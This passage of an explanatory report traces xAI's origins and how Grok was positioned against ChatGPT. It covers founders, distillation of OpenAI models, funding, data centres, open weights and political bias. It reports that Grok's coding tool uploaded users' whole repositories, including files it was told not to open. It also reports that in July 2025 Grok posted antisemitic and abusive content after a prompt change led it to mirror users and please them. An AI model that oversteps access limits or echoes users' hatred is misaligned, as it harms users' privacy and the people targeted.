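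Musk testified in 2026 that xAI was "technically a competitor" but "much, much smaller than OpenAI", as The Citizen reported in *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026). xAI did have far fewer users. But OpenAI was telling the jury that Musk had sued to help his own company, which gave him good reason to play down the rivalry, so his 2023 answer is the better guide to what he intended.

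### Musk's stated reasons

Musk gave his fullest explanation at the Twitter Spaces event. He recalled his argument with Larry Page and Google's purchase of DeepMind, which by his estimate had left Google's parent company with three-quarters of the world's AI talent. He said he had helped create OpenAI as a counterweight, but it was now "super closed source and frankly voracious for profit". He believed AGI was going to happen and that he could do little to influence the outcome as a spectator. As a participant, he said, he could "create a competitive alternative" that he hoped would be better than Google DeepMind or OpenAI with Microsoft.

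Altman had made essentially the same argument to Musk in May 2015, but Musk now counted OpenAI among those who should not be left to build AI alone.

Another reason Musk gave at the event was that nobody should want one company to dominate AI, because competition "makes companies honest". *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023) quotes Kyle Kosic, who had left OpenAI to join xAI, similarly calling monopolization by a couple of firms the biggest danger of AI. Musk also said that training an AI to be politically correct was dangerous because it taught the machine to lie, and that xAI would be free to give answers that offended people because it had no public shareholders. xAI lost this last advantage in June 2026, when SpaceX, which by then included xAI, went public.

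At the 2026 trial, the lawyers were more interested in why Musk had founded xAI as a business than in why he had founded it at all. Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, pointed out that Musk had not started a nonprofit since leaving OpenAI. "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI, but they stole the charity," Musk replied. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he agreed that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI carries the same risk. He said repeatedly that he had nothing against for-profit AI companies and objected only to turning a nonprofit into one.

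This position is consistent, but it makes Musk's anger at OpenAI a poor explanation for xAI. If he feared the profit motive, he had a reason to give his own lab a different structure. If he was angry about the broken promise, he could sue OpenAI, as he later did, but starting a second AI company would not make OpenAI keep it.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, which Musk had funded and advised, published an open letter in late March 2023. It asked AI developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". More than 1,100 academics and industry figures signed it, according to Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI's safety record in deposition, defends xAI's Grok*.

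OpenAI alleges that the pause would have stalled it while everyone else, especially Musk, caught up. The letter's terms support this account of the pause's effect. xAI had no model in March 2023 and could have spent the six months hiring people, buying chips and training smaller systems without going near the limit. Reid Hoffman, who had helped to fund OpenAI after Musk stopped, said at xAI's launch that he looked "a little bit askance" at anyone who signed a pause while speeding up his own work. Hoffman was not neutral, since he had sat on OpenAI's board and co-founded another competitor, Inflection AI.

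Lopatto and Robertson write that Musk signed the letter shortly before he incorporated xAI, while OpenAI says he signed it days afterwards. OpenAI must be right, because the letter uses GPT-4 as its benchmark and GPT-4 came out five days after the incorporation.

Savitt asked Musk why he had not disclosed the company, and Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed. This may explain why he saw no need to disclose the company, but it also suggests he did not expect the letter to stop anyone.

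His remark about spectators and participants is a better defence, although he did not offer it as an answer to this charge. A person can want every lab to pause and still want a lab of his own in case the others refuse. Musk incorporated xAI before the other labs had a chance to refuse, but he could reasonably predict that they would, and preparing for that is not dishonest. His silence about the company is harder to defend. The public took his signature as the opinion of a worried outsider, and would have given it less weight had it known he was buying thousands of processors.

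By July Musk was asking for much less. According to a summary of the Spaces event that xAI posted, reproduced in *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, he said that regulation should not slow AI down for long, though a little slowing down was fine for the sake of safety. In 2026 his lawyers wanted an expert to tell the jury about the risk of human extinction. Judge Gonzalez Rogers limited the testimony and called it "ironic" that Musk, despite these risks, was creating a company in the same field. Musk had been warning about AI for years before he had anything to gain from a pause, so the letter is weak evidence that he was pretending to be afraid, but his fear did not stop him from starting xAI.

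### Testing the causes

A but-for test is a way to judge whether something would have happened without a particular cause. The table includes two such tests for each candidate cause, because Musk might have founded an AI company anyway, but in a different year. The last column is about the cause itself. The answers are judgements based on the evidence, and nobody can check them.

| Cause to remove | Would Musk still have founded an AI company? | In 2023? | Could the cause have existed without OpenAI? |
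|---|---|---|---|
| Anger at OpenAI's change of course | Probably | Probably | No |
| Fear of a field led by Google and by Microsoft with OpenAI | Uncertain | Uncertain | The fear of Google, yes |
| Objection to political bias in chatbots | Yes | Probably | Yes, once someone released a popular chatbot |
| The commercial opening | Perhaps | No | Yes, if another firm had a similar success |
| Twitter's data | Yes | Probably | Yes |
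| The wish for a lab under his own control | Probably not | No | Yes |

Musk was already planning AGI work at Tesla in early 2018, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, so his wish for his own lab did not depend on a sense of betrayal. In a 2024 memo responding to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, speculated about a more personal motive, writing that Musk's claims "may stem from Elon's regrets about not being involved" (reported in Fortune, 2024). Regret would explain the timing of xAI's founding better than anger about OpenAI's legal form, because Musk had far more to regret after ChatGPT succeeded.

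The for-profit arm that Musk came to resent brought in Microsoft's first $1 billion in 2019, along with the computing power OpenAI needed. If OpenAI had remained a charity, Musk would have had no grievance, but OpenAI might not have been able to build ChatGPT.

Musk's oldest reason was the fear that a few companies would dominate AI. He gave it for OpenAI in 2015, for the Tesla plan in 2018 and for xAI in 2023, each time with Google as a main opponent. The but-for test can mislead here because it counts something as a cause only if the result would not have happened without it, and so misses cases where either of two causes would have been enough. Google alone had been enough to make Musk want a counterweight in 2015, so he would still have had much of this motive in 2023 without Microsoft and OpenAI. He would also have kept much of it without Google. This reason would have disappeared only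 if he had trusted both groups.

Musk's complaint about political bias in chatbots probably influenced the kind of chatbot he wanted more than his decision to start a company. It cannot have motivated his plans in 2017 and 2018, because there were no popular chatbots to complain about then. The complaint surfaced in 2023, in the same weeks as the news of Babuschkin's recruitment, and the project took its provisional name from it.

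Twitter's data was a weaker motive than it appears. Musk told Isaacson that he recognized its value for AI only after he bought the company, and called it a "side benefit". At the Spaces event he said that xAI would train on public tweets, but also that every AI organization had already done so, "in all cases illegally". If that is true, his rivals had obtained the data without owning Twitter. He added that AI developers would eventually run out of human-written text and need systems that generated their own. Owning Twitter did let him limit what others could collect from then on, which gave xAI an advantage over later competitors.

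The commercial opportunity best explains when Musk founded xAI. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020 and a model that could write computer code in 2021, and neither led Musk to found a company. At the 2026 trial, Savitt argued that Musk had acted only once ChatGPT took off, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. Axios reported that Savitt also portrayed Musk as at least as eager to profit from AGI as OpenAI's own team. The plans for xAI were commercial from the beginning, with investor talks in the spring and a promise in July of products for consumers and businesses. Musk turned down OpenAI stock, but that shows only that he did not want to make money from OpenAI.

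The timing alone doesn't show whether Musk acted out of ambition or fear, since someone who feared AI would also have taken notice of ChatGPT. His forecasts count slightly against fear. In 2020 he said that AI could become vastly smarter than humans as early as 2025, but in July 2023 he thought AGI would arrive in 2029, give or take a year. He makes such predictions loosely, but they don't suggest that ChatGPT convinced him the danger was closer than he had believed.

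Musk's wish for control explains why he took part by starting his own company when he had easier options. He could have bought the stock that Altman offered and argued from inside OpenAI, or invested in one of its smaller competitors. He had invested in DeepMind without running it, and had joined OpenAI on the same basis before he asked for control of it in 2017. In 2023 he made himself the only director of a new company. He had wanted control for at least five and a half years by then, so that wish cannot explain why he acted that winter.

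### OpenAI as opponent and as proof of the market

Musk set out to oppose OpenAI, whose ChatGPT also showed how many people wanted a chatbot. The years from 2019 to 2022 roughly show how he acted on that opposition before the demand was clear. OpenAI had taken Microsoft's money and Musk had publicly called it captured, but he responded by suggesting a new name for it rather than starting a rival company.

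If OpenAI had never existed and Google had released the first hugely popular chatbot, Musk might well have founded a company in response, because he had wanted to keep AI out of Page's hands since 2013. He would have had nobody to accuse of betrayal, though, and he probably would not have founded the company in March 2023.

ChatGPT's success therefore had more influence on when Musk founded xAI, while his grievance against OpenAI had more influence on how he presented it. He presented xAI as a truthful third option, run by a man who had helped to found OpenAI as a charity and seen it go wrong. Another company might eventually have proved that the market existed, but Musk would not have had the same grievance against a lab he hadn't helped to found.

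## What xAI drew from OpenAI: people, methods, model outputs and money

In July 2023 Musk had a company, a website and thousands of Nvidia processors, but no model. He needed researchers, a working method, training material and much more money. xAI got some of each from OpenAI or because of it, though it relied far more on Google for researchers.

### The founding team

Eleven researchers and engineers founded xAI with Musk. Beltran (2023), in *xAI org chart*, compiled most of the earlier employers in this table.

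| Founder | Earlier employers | Left xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind, OpenAI | August 2025 |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | April 2024 |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google, DeepMind | March 2026 |
| Tony Wu | Google | February 2026 |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | February 2025 |
| Toby Pohlen | DeepMind | February 2026 |
| Zihang Dai | Google | March 2026 |
| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind | March 2026 |
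| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | February 2026 |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft | January 2026 |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | March 2026 |

Two of the eleven had worked at OpenAI and seven at Google or DeepMind, with Babuschkin in both groups. These counts are slightly uncertain. Metz and McBride describe Zhang as a Toronto academic who, like Ba, had been an intern at DeepMind, while Beltran calls him a former DeepMind research scientist. The newsletter The Default State also lists OpenAI in Wu's history, but Beltran lists only Google. On any of these counts, at least twice as many founders had worked at Google or DeepMind as at OpenAI.

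The two OpenAI veterans, however, held important jobs. Babuschkin was chief engineer, and Kosic oversaw infrastructure, the machines and software on which xAI trained its models. xAI's website said that team members had worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as well as DeepMind's AlphaCode, a program that writes code (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk launches new AI company xAI to unlock mysteries* repeated the claim). OpenAI had published very little about how it built GPT-4, so first-hand experience of that work was hard to get elsewhere. The team's best-known scientific contribution was the paper on Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network during training, which Ba co-wrote in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed. By the time xAI launched, it had more than 95,000 citations, which made it the most-cited paper in AI.

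Altman told the jury in 2026 that Musk had tried to poach OpenAI's staff, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The founding team only weakly supports that charge. Babuschkin seems to have come to xAI from DeepMind, so Kosic is the only likely direct hire from OpenAI. Kosic was also the first of the eleven to leave xAI. Fortune (2024) found from his LinkedIn profile that he was back at OpenAI within a year of xAI's launch. xAI later accused OpenAI in court of taking its staff and trade secrets.

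Fortune (2026) reported that six of Musk's eleven cofounders had left by 11 February 2026, five of them within about a year. Babuschkin left to start a venture capital firm, and Yang left because of Lyme disease. Ba resigned amid tensions over demands to improve the models, according to The Next Web (2026). In March, managers from SpaceX and Tesla audited the company and more founders left. By 28 March all eleven were gone, and Musk said that xAI was being "rebuilt from the foundations up". Much of what the founders knew presumably remained in xAI's software and working habits. But from that spring Musk was the only founder still making decisions, so the company's later conduct reflects his decisions more than those of the people he had hired from other labs.

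### A method that anyone could read about

In 2023, a company could build a chatbot in three steps. First, it pretrained a large model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text from the web and other sources. The model learned a lot about language and facts this way, but it didn't reliably answer questions helpfully. The company then had people write good answers or choose the better of two, and trained the model further on their answers and choices. Finally, it released the model to the public through a simple chat window.

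Only some of these methods originated at OpenAI. Google researchers published the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, in 2017. The same year, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind jointly showed how to train a system on human preferences. OpenAI then did much of the work of combining the two. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 described how much a model improved with size, and in early 2022 OpenAI explained in detail how it used human feedback to make such a model follow instructions. By 2023, xAI could have learned the main steps from published papers without hiring anyone from OpenAI.

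Readers could not tell from the papers which line of research was worth billions of dollars. In 2017 OpenAI itself had wanted its extra processors for work on the video game Dota 2. ChatGPT showed later companies which line it was, so xAI did not have to spend years finding out.

Grok-1, the first model that xAI released to users, followed the same steps. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking AI training, described it as a transformer pretrained to predict the next token and then tuned on feedback from humans and from an earlier model, Grok-0. According to xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company trained Grok-0 after its launch in July and developed Grok-1 "over the last four months", with most of the improvement in the last two. The post, dated 3 November, gives these scores, in per cent:

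| Test | GPT-3.5 | Grok-1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics word problems (GSM8k) | 57.1 | 62.9 | 92.0 |
| Multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 70.0 | 73.0 | 86.4 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 48.1 | 63.2 | 67 |
| Harder school mathematics (MATH) | 23.5 | 23.9 | 42.5 |
| Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics | 41 | 59 | 68 |

GPT-3.5 was the model behind the original ChatGPT, so a year after ChatGPT's release, xAI had slightly overtaken its first version but was still well short of GPT-4. OpenAI researchers had written two of the four standard tests, GSM8k and HumanEval. The other two came from a group led by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advised xAI.

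These are xAI's own figures, and a model can score well on a public test because its training text contained the answers. xAI added the Hungarian exam as a check because, it said, the exam came out at the end of May 2023, after xAI had collected its data. But according to Weights & Biases, Grok-1 has knowledge of events up to the third quarter of 2023. If that is right, some of the training data was newer than the exam, and the check is weaker evidence than xAI claimed.

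The speed is impressive but easy to overstate. xAI launched in July, four months before the post, but by then the company was already four months old and Musk had been buying processors since at least April. xAI wrote its own training software using the programming language Rust and two free tools created by Google engineers, Kubernetes and JAX. It also rented computers. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder and a friend of Musk, said in September 2023 that xAI had signed a contract to train on Oracle's cloud, TechCrunch reported. TechCrunch put the cluster behind Grok-1 at "tens of thousands" of graphics processors. xAI mentions synchronizing that many in its post, but later says that the next jump in capability will require it, so Grok-1 may have needed fewer.

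### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model picks up some of the stronger model's skills and much of its style, and the developer spends less on paying people to write examples. The developer needs only the access to the stronger model that any customer has. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) calls the practice common but less and less accepted, and notes that the US government has accused China of industrial espionage for it.

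On 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, asked Musk in court whether xAI had done this with OpenAI's models. Musk answered that AI companies generally did. Savitt said that was a yes, and Musk replied, "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*. Musk also said it was standard practice to use other companies' models to validate one's own, which could mean just comparing answers.

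Musk had good reason to deny it, so his answer is good evidence that xAI distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. It gives almost no indication of how much, because he did not name a version of Grok, a period or a quantity of data, and a few thousand copied answers would matter far less than millions. His claim that everyone does it was convenient for him, but it fits Semafor's description and makes xAI's case less unusual. Any company that entered the field after ChatGPT could have taken the same shortcut, which was less useful earlier because there was much less worth copying.

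Grok had already aroused suspicion in December 2023, within weeks of its release, when a user posted a screenshot on X of it refusing a request because the request went against OpenAI's use-case policy. Babuschkin replied that the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and that xAI had accidentally picked some up in its training data. He said xAI had used none of OpenAI's code and would fix the problem in later versions.

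His explanation is plausible. xAI collected its data at least several months after ChatGPT's release, and by then people had posted huge numbers of its answers online, including its stock refusals. Musk's testimony makes deliberate copying easier to believe, but does not show that such copying caused this refusal. Even if his explanation is right, Grok had picked up some of OpenAI's policies without anyone at xAI choosing them.

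### The dispute over Cursor

The question of what Musk's companies might do with OpenAI's models came up again in the summer of 2026, this time over Cursor, a popular program in which software developers write code with the help of AI models from several companies. Cursor had used OpenAI's models for almost four years. In April SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. It exercised that right in June and completed the purchase on 14 August. According to Fortune (2026), the aim was a strong coding agent (an AI system that writes and changes software with little supervision) to compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. SpaceX said it was already training a model jointly with Cursor.

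Two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, the latest date its contract allowed, and would not provide new models in the meantime. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) said that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had "admitted" under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also said that its upcoming model, Astra, put it under a new level of accountability for how customers used its technology.

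The second precedent goes further than the reported testimony, in which Musk conceded some distillation. It was OpenAI that concluded he had broken its terms, which forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models. Distilling those models for Grok would normally be a breach, and OpenAI fairly adds that xAI's own terms are similar.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. The cutoff would therefore have inconvenienced SpaceX but done little to stop anyone there who was determined to distil OpenAI's models.

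OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended Cursor's access on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models available to customers of the product, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build two days earlier. The agreement contains stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), and gives more developers and businesses access to Astra. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI did not explain the reversal, and cites TechCrunch's guess that it wanted the revenue before going public.

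### Investors and the ChatGPT boom

xAI began with little outside money by the standards of the industry, and within about two years was raising it in tens of billions.

| Date | Round or deal | New money | xAI's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Series A | $135 million | $673 million |
| May 2024 | Series B | $6 billion | $24 billion |
| December 2024 | Series C | $6 billion | $50 billion |
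| March 2025 | Merger with X | None | $80 billion, without X |
| June 2025 | Shares and debt | About $5 billion of each | More than $120 billion, with X |
| January 2026 | Series E | $20 billion | About $230 billion, with X |
| February 2026 | Sale to SpaceX | None, paid in SpaceX shares | $250 billion, with X |

None of this money came from OpenAI, but the boom that ChatGPT started may have brought in much of it. Investors have not said what they would have done without ChatGPT, so the best evidence is a comparison with earlier years. The donations OpenAI had received by 2021 totaled about as much as xAI raised in its first round. In May 2024, xAI raised $6 billion in a single round, although its chatbot trailed GPT-4 and it had no long record of research. Musk was publicly associated with both ventures, but the demand for AI had changed in between.

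The comparison is imperfect. Donors to a charity and investors in a company want different things, and the 2017 plan for a for-profit OpenAI collapsed before anyone tested what investors would pay. Microsoft's first $1 billion investment, in 2019, shows that at least one company would spend heavily on language models before ChatGPT. Tesla and SpaceX were also worth far more in 2024 than in 2018, and the people who had made money from them had reason to back Musk again.

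Musk's personal following helped xAI raise money. In November 2023 he said that X's investors, who had originally put their money into a social network, would own 25% of xAI. SpaceX agreed to invest $2 billion in 2025, about two-fifths of the equity raised that summer. But BlackRock, Fidelity and the venture capital firms Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz also bought shares, and they had many other companies to choose from. Without ChatGPT or a similar success, Musk could probably have raised hundreds of millions of dollars for an AI lab, perhaps a few billion, but probably not the $12 billion he raised in 2024.

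### Colossus

xAI spent much of the money on computing power, and here it copied least. In December 2023 Musk had Nvidia send X 12,000 processors that it had set aside for Tesla, and gave Tesla some of X's later orders in exchange. In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build a data centre in the city. Construction of Colossus, as xAI named it, took 122 days, and the centre was fully operational that December.

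xAI saved time by not waiting for the electricity grid. Colossus needed up to 150 megawatts, and while xAI was still negotiating with the city it brought in 14 portable gas generators. In spring 2025 volunteers flew over the site with a thermal camera and saw at least 33 generators giving off heat. Environmental groups said that xAI was running them illegally, without the necessary permits. The county health department issued an air permit in July 2025, about seven months after Colossus had become fully operational.

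The same thing happened with Colossus 2, the much larger data centre that followed. In April 2026 the NAACP and other civil rights groups sued xAI over missing federal permits. In July Reuters counted 59 gas turbines, with potential emissions far above the level that requires such permits. By September the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. xAI had planned for nearly 2 gigawatts in total and at least a million processors.

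Colossus still owed something to OpenAI, where Sutskever had impressed on Musk how much progress depended on computing power. The investors who paid for Colossus came in during the AI boom, and Musk was in a hurry partly because he had started years behind OpenAI. But the engineering relied on Nvidia's chips and on Musk's habit of building first and settling the permits later, which he had not learned from OpenAI.

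Although Colossus was running and Colossus 2 was under way, the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that xAI's work on coding was faltering and that Musk was pushing out more of the founders. A month later SpaceX secured its option on Cursor.

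## How Grok was set against ChatGPT and other chatbots

When xAI announced Grok in November 2023, ChatGPT was almost a year old, and it was the product most people had in mind when they said "chatbot". A company that enters a market late can describe its product by how it differs from the leader's, as the makers of 7 Up did in the late 1960s when they advertised their lemon-lime drink as "the Uncola". Customers already know the rival, so the company has less to explain. But if ChatGPT starts answering more questions, a chatbot that "refuses less" loses its selling point, even though it hasn't changed. Engineers who have to build something unlike ChatGPT also know how it should differ, but not by how much.

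Musk and xAI promised that Grok would look for the truth instead of being politically correct like other chatbots, and that it would answer questions the others refused. They also promised that xAI would be open, unlike OpenAI, which had become closed.

### The launch

In its launch announcement, xAI wrote that it had modeled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams' comic science-fiction novel, and had given it "a rebellious streak". It said Grok would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Musk wrote that it was "based & loves sarcasm", according to PYMNTS's *Musk Unveils ‘Spicy’ and ‘Rebellious’ AI Chatbot Grok*. (In internet slang, a "based" person says what they think and doesn't care who objects.) The next day he posted an answer from Grok beside one from a "typical GPT", to show that only Grok had current information. SlashGear's *Elon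 Musk's xAI Reveals Grok, An AI Chatbot That Answers 'Spicy Questions'* reproduced the post. ChatGPT's paying users could already search the web, but only Grok had live access to posts on X.

When Fortune (2023) asked ChatGPT what it would not answer, ChatGPT listed political bias, propaganda, conspiracy theories and "nonsensical content". Chatbots don't reliably describe their own rules, but this was the sort of caution xAI was mocking. The promise of spicy answers helped Grok go viral, according to The Conversation.

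Some of the launch text did not compare Grok with its rivals. xAI wanted its tools to be useful to people of "all backgrounds and political views" and to empower users "subject to the law". It also promised to work on safeguards against catastrophic misuse, but did not explain how it would combine them with a chatbot that would answer almost anything.

### Fewer refusals

Musk advertised this promise by sharing a screenshot in which Grok explained how to make cocaine. He noted that anyone could find the same information with a web search. In August 2024 xAI added an image generator that used a model from the German company Black Forest Labs. A reporter for The Verge got it to produce pictures of politicians, copyrighted cartoon characters, terrorism and drug use. The generator refused only one of her requests, for a picture of a naked woman.

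The best measurement of how often Grok refuses requests comes from SpeechMap, a public test that a pseudonymous developer released in the spring of 2025. It sends politically contested requests to many models and uses other AI models to judge whether each one complied. Grok 3 complied with 96.2% of the requests, against an average of 71.3% for all the models. AI judges make mistakes, but the gap of about 25 points is too large to blame on them, so Grok 3 did refuse less often, as xAI had promised.

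xAI later reduced some of the differences between Grok and other chatbots. After Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024, Grok falsely told users that ballot deadlines had passed in nine states and that the Democrats therefore could not replace him. In August, several states' chief election officials complained, and xAI began directing users who asked about elections to a government website. In December 2024, xAI removed an "edgy" setting called fun mode.

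Meanwhile, Grok's rivals became more like it. In February 2025 OpenAI revised the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to say that they should not avoid a topic merely because it is controversial. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly asks ten leading chatbots about false claims in the news. The chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 but never did a year later, so willingness to answer such questions no longer set Grok apart.

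Fewer refusals were also the easiest promise to keep. Training a model to decline requests takes work, and a start-up can do less of it. Users notice fewer refusals within minutes, but they may never find out that an answer was wrong.

### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and modify the model without asking the developer.

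On 29 February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, complaining among other things that the company had become closed. OpenAI replied on 5 March by publishing old emails, including one in which Musk answered "Yup" to Sutskever's argument for becoming less open. On 11 March Musk announced that xAI would open-source Grok that week, and on 17 March xAI released the weights of Grok-1.

The timing suggests that Musk wanted to answer the obvious question of why his own company was closed. But he had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2023 that he leaned towards opening models after a delay, perhaps of six months, so the lawsuit may have affected when he opened the model more than whether he did.

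| Date | Developer and model | Licence | Status at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | OpenAI, GPT-2 (largest version) | Modified MIT, very permissive | Nine months after OpenAI announced it |
| 17 March 2024 | xAI, Grok-1 | Apache 2.0, very permissive | xAI announced its successor 12 days later |
| 5 August 2025 | OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Apache 2.0 | New |
| 23 August 2025 | xAI, Grok 2.5 | xAI's own licence, with limits on commercial use | About a year old and two generations behind |

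Grok-1 has 314 billion parameters, which was large for an open release at the time. xAI released the raw model, before the tuning that turned it into a chatbot, and did not publish the training data. OpenAI had not released the weights of a language model since GPT-2, so the two companies did differ in openness in March 2024.

xAI kept Grok-1.5 closed, as well as Grok 3 and every model after it. When Musk released Grok 2.5, he said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, but xAI had not released it by the autumn of 2026. The licence for Grok 2.5 also forbids using it to train other large models. Musk later conceded in court that xAI had "partly" done this with OpenAI's models. By August 2025 OpenAI's latest open models were newer than xAI's and had fewer restrictions.

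xAI gave OpenAI little reason to change course. In January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had caused a sensation days earlier by releasing a strong one.

xAI tended to open things when it was under pressure. It published Grok's standing instructions in May 2025 after a scandal over them. In July 2026 a researcher reported that Grok Build, its coding tool, was uploading users' entire code repositories to xAI's storage, including files they had told it not to open. xAI turned the uploads off the same day, and two days later it published the tool's source code under the Apache licence. That is useful openness, but it is a different thing from the general principle on which Musk sued OpenAI.

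### Political lean and accuracy

Musk said he wanted Grok, which he first called TruthGPT, to be "maximally truth-seeking". He contrasted this with being "politically correct", and in July 2023 he cited HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as a warning. This contrast conflates political lean with accuracy, though a chatbot can be accurate while leaning left or wrong while offending everyone. Researchers have measured the two separately.

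The first paying users got access to Grok in December 2023 and soon found that it gave progressive answers on climate change, social justice and transgender identity. David Rozado, a research scientist, gave it the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with left-right and authoritarian-libertarian scales. Grok came out left-wing and libertarian, slightly more so than ChatGPT. Musk promised "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". The test forces a model to choose among statements it might never produce in conversation, so Grok's exact position means little, but the comparison with ChatGPT is more useful because both took the same test.

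In May 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published a much larger study, in which about 10,000 Americans judged 24 models' answers to 30 political questions, producing some 180,000 ratings. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left. They perceived the strongest lean in OpenAI's models and the weakest in Google's. xAI had launched Grok as the alternative to ChatGPT eighteen months earlier, but its models had the second-strongest perceived lean. The study measured people's perceptions, which may not match how fair the answers were.

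Grok's answers moved to the right in the summer of 2025. That September, The New York Times published an analysis of thousands of them, comparing older and newer versions of Grok. The newer versions put more blame on the left for political violence and described the "woke mind virus" as a significant risk. Several changes came shortly after Musk had publicly disagreed with one of Grok's answers. The changes therefore moved Grok towards its owner's opinions rather than towards neutrality.

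In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gave models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposite political sides. Claude graded whether the two answers were equally good. Grok 4 did well and almost never refused. Anthropic was comparing its own models with competitors' and using its own model as the judge, but any resulting bias would hardly have favoured Grok. The result is compatible with the Times' analysis, because a model can argue well for both sides on request and still lean one way when a user asks what is true.

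In early 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested the accuracy of eight chatbots by giving them excerpts from 200 news articles and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. In August 2025, NewsGuard tested chatbots on ten false claims circulating in the news, presenting each claim in three ways, from an innocent question to a request for propaganda.

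| Test, in per cent | Grok | ChatGPT or its model | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about news articles (Tow Center) | 94 | 67 | 37 (Perplexity) |
| False news claims repeated (NewsGuard) | 33 | 40 | 10 (Claude) |
| Even-handed pairs of answers (Anthropic) | 96 | 89 | 97 (Gemini) |

Neither accuracy test supports the slogan, because a chatbot whose makers cared about truth above all should have come near the top of at least one. The Tow Center did test only a narrow skill and used a beta version of Grok 3, so its 94% error rate does not mean that Grok was wrong about nearly everything. NewsGuard used only 30 prompts, and the gap between Grok and ChatGPT was two answers. The seven-answer gap between Grok and Claude is harder to dismiss.

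Live access to X, which xAI had called a "unique and fundamental advantage", also made some of Grok's errors worse. In April 2024 verified users spread a false story that Iran had attacked Israel. Grok, which wrote news summaries for X, produced a headline and a paragraph about it. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a group that studies extremism and disinformation, reported that Grok cited X posts by journalists from the Russian state broadcaster RT. ChatGPT also cited many Russian state-linked sources.

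### July 2025

A system prompt is a set of instructions, normally hidden from users, that the developer puts at the start of every conversation. xAI had begun to publish Grok's, so outsiders could follow what happened in July 2025 unusually closely.

In June a user complained that Grok's answers were too progressive, and Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". On 4 July he announced, "We have improved @Grok significantly". The new system prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them.

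On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic messages on X. When a user asked it to identify a woman in a picture, it called her a radical leftist named Cindy Steinberg and drew attention to "that surname". The name came from a troll account that had celebrated children's deaths in floods in Texas. The woman in the picture had nothing to do with the account. Grok wrote that Adolf Hitler would be the right person to deal with such "anti-white hate", because he would "spot the pattern". It repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in a 1992 video game, and endorsed a second Holocaust.

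Grok also posted abuse about people other than Jews. It posted obscene insults in Polish about Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Users got it to describe breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer, and raping him. After it insulted President Erdoğan and his late mother, a Turkish court ordered the authorities to block access to it.

X deleted many of the posts, and by that evening Grok had stopped giving written replies. xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims. The next day, Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users and too eager to please, and xAI launched Grok 4.

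On 12 July xAI apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior". It blamed code "upstream" of the bot, not the language model itself, and said the code had been active for 16 hours. An update had restored older instructions that told Grok to be "maximally based", to tell it like it is and not to fear offending people who were politically correct. They also told it to match the tone, context and language of the posts it answered, so it wrote like an extremist when users did.

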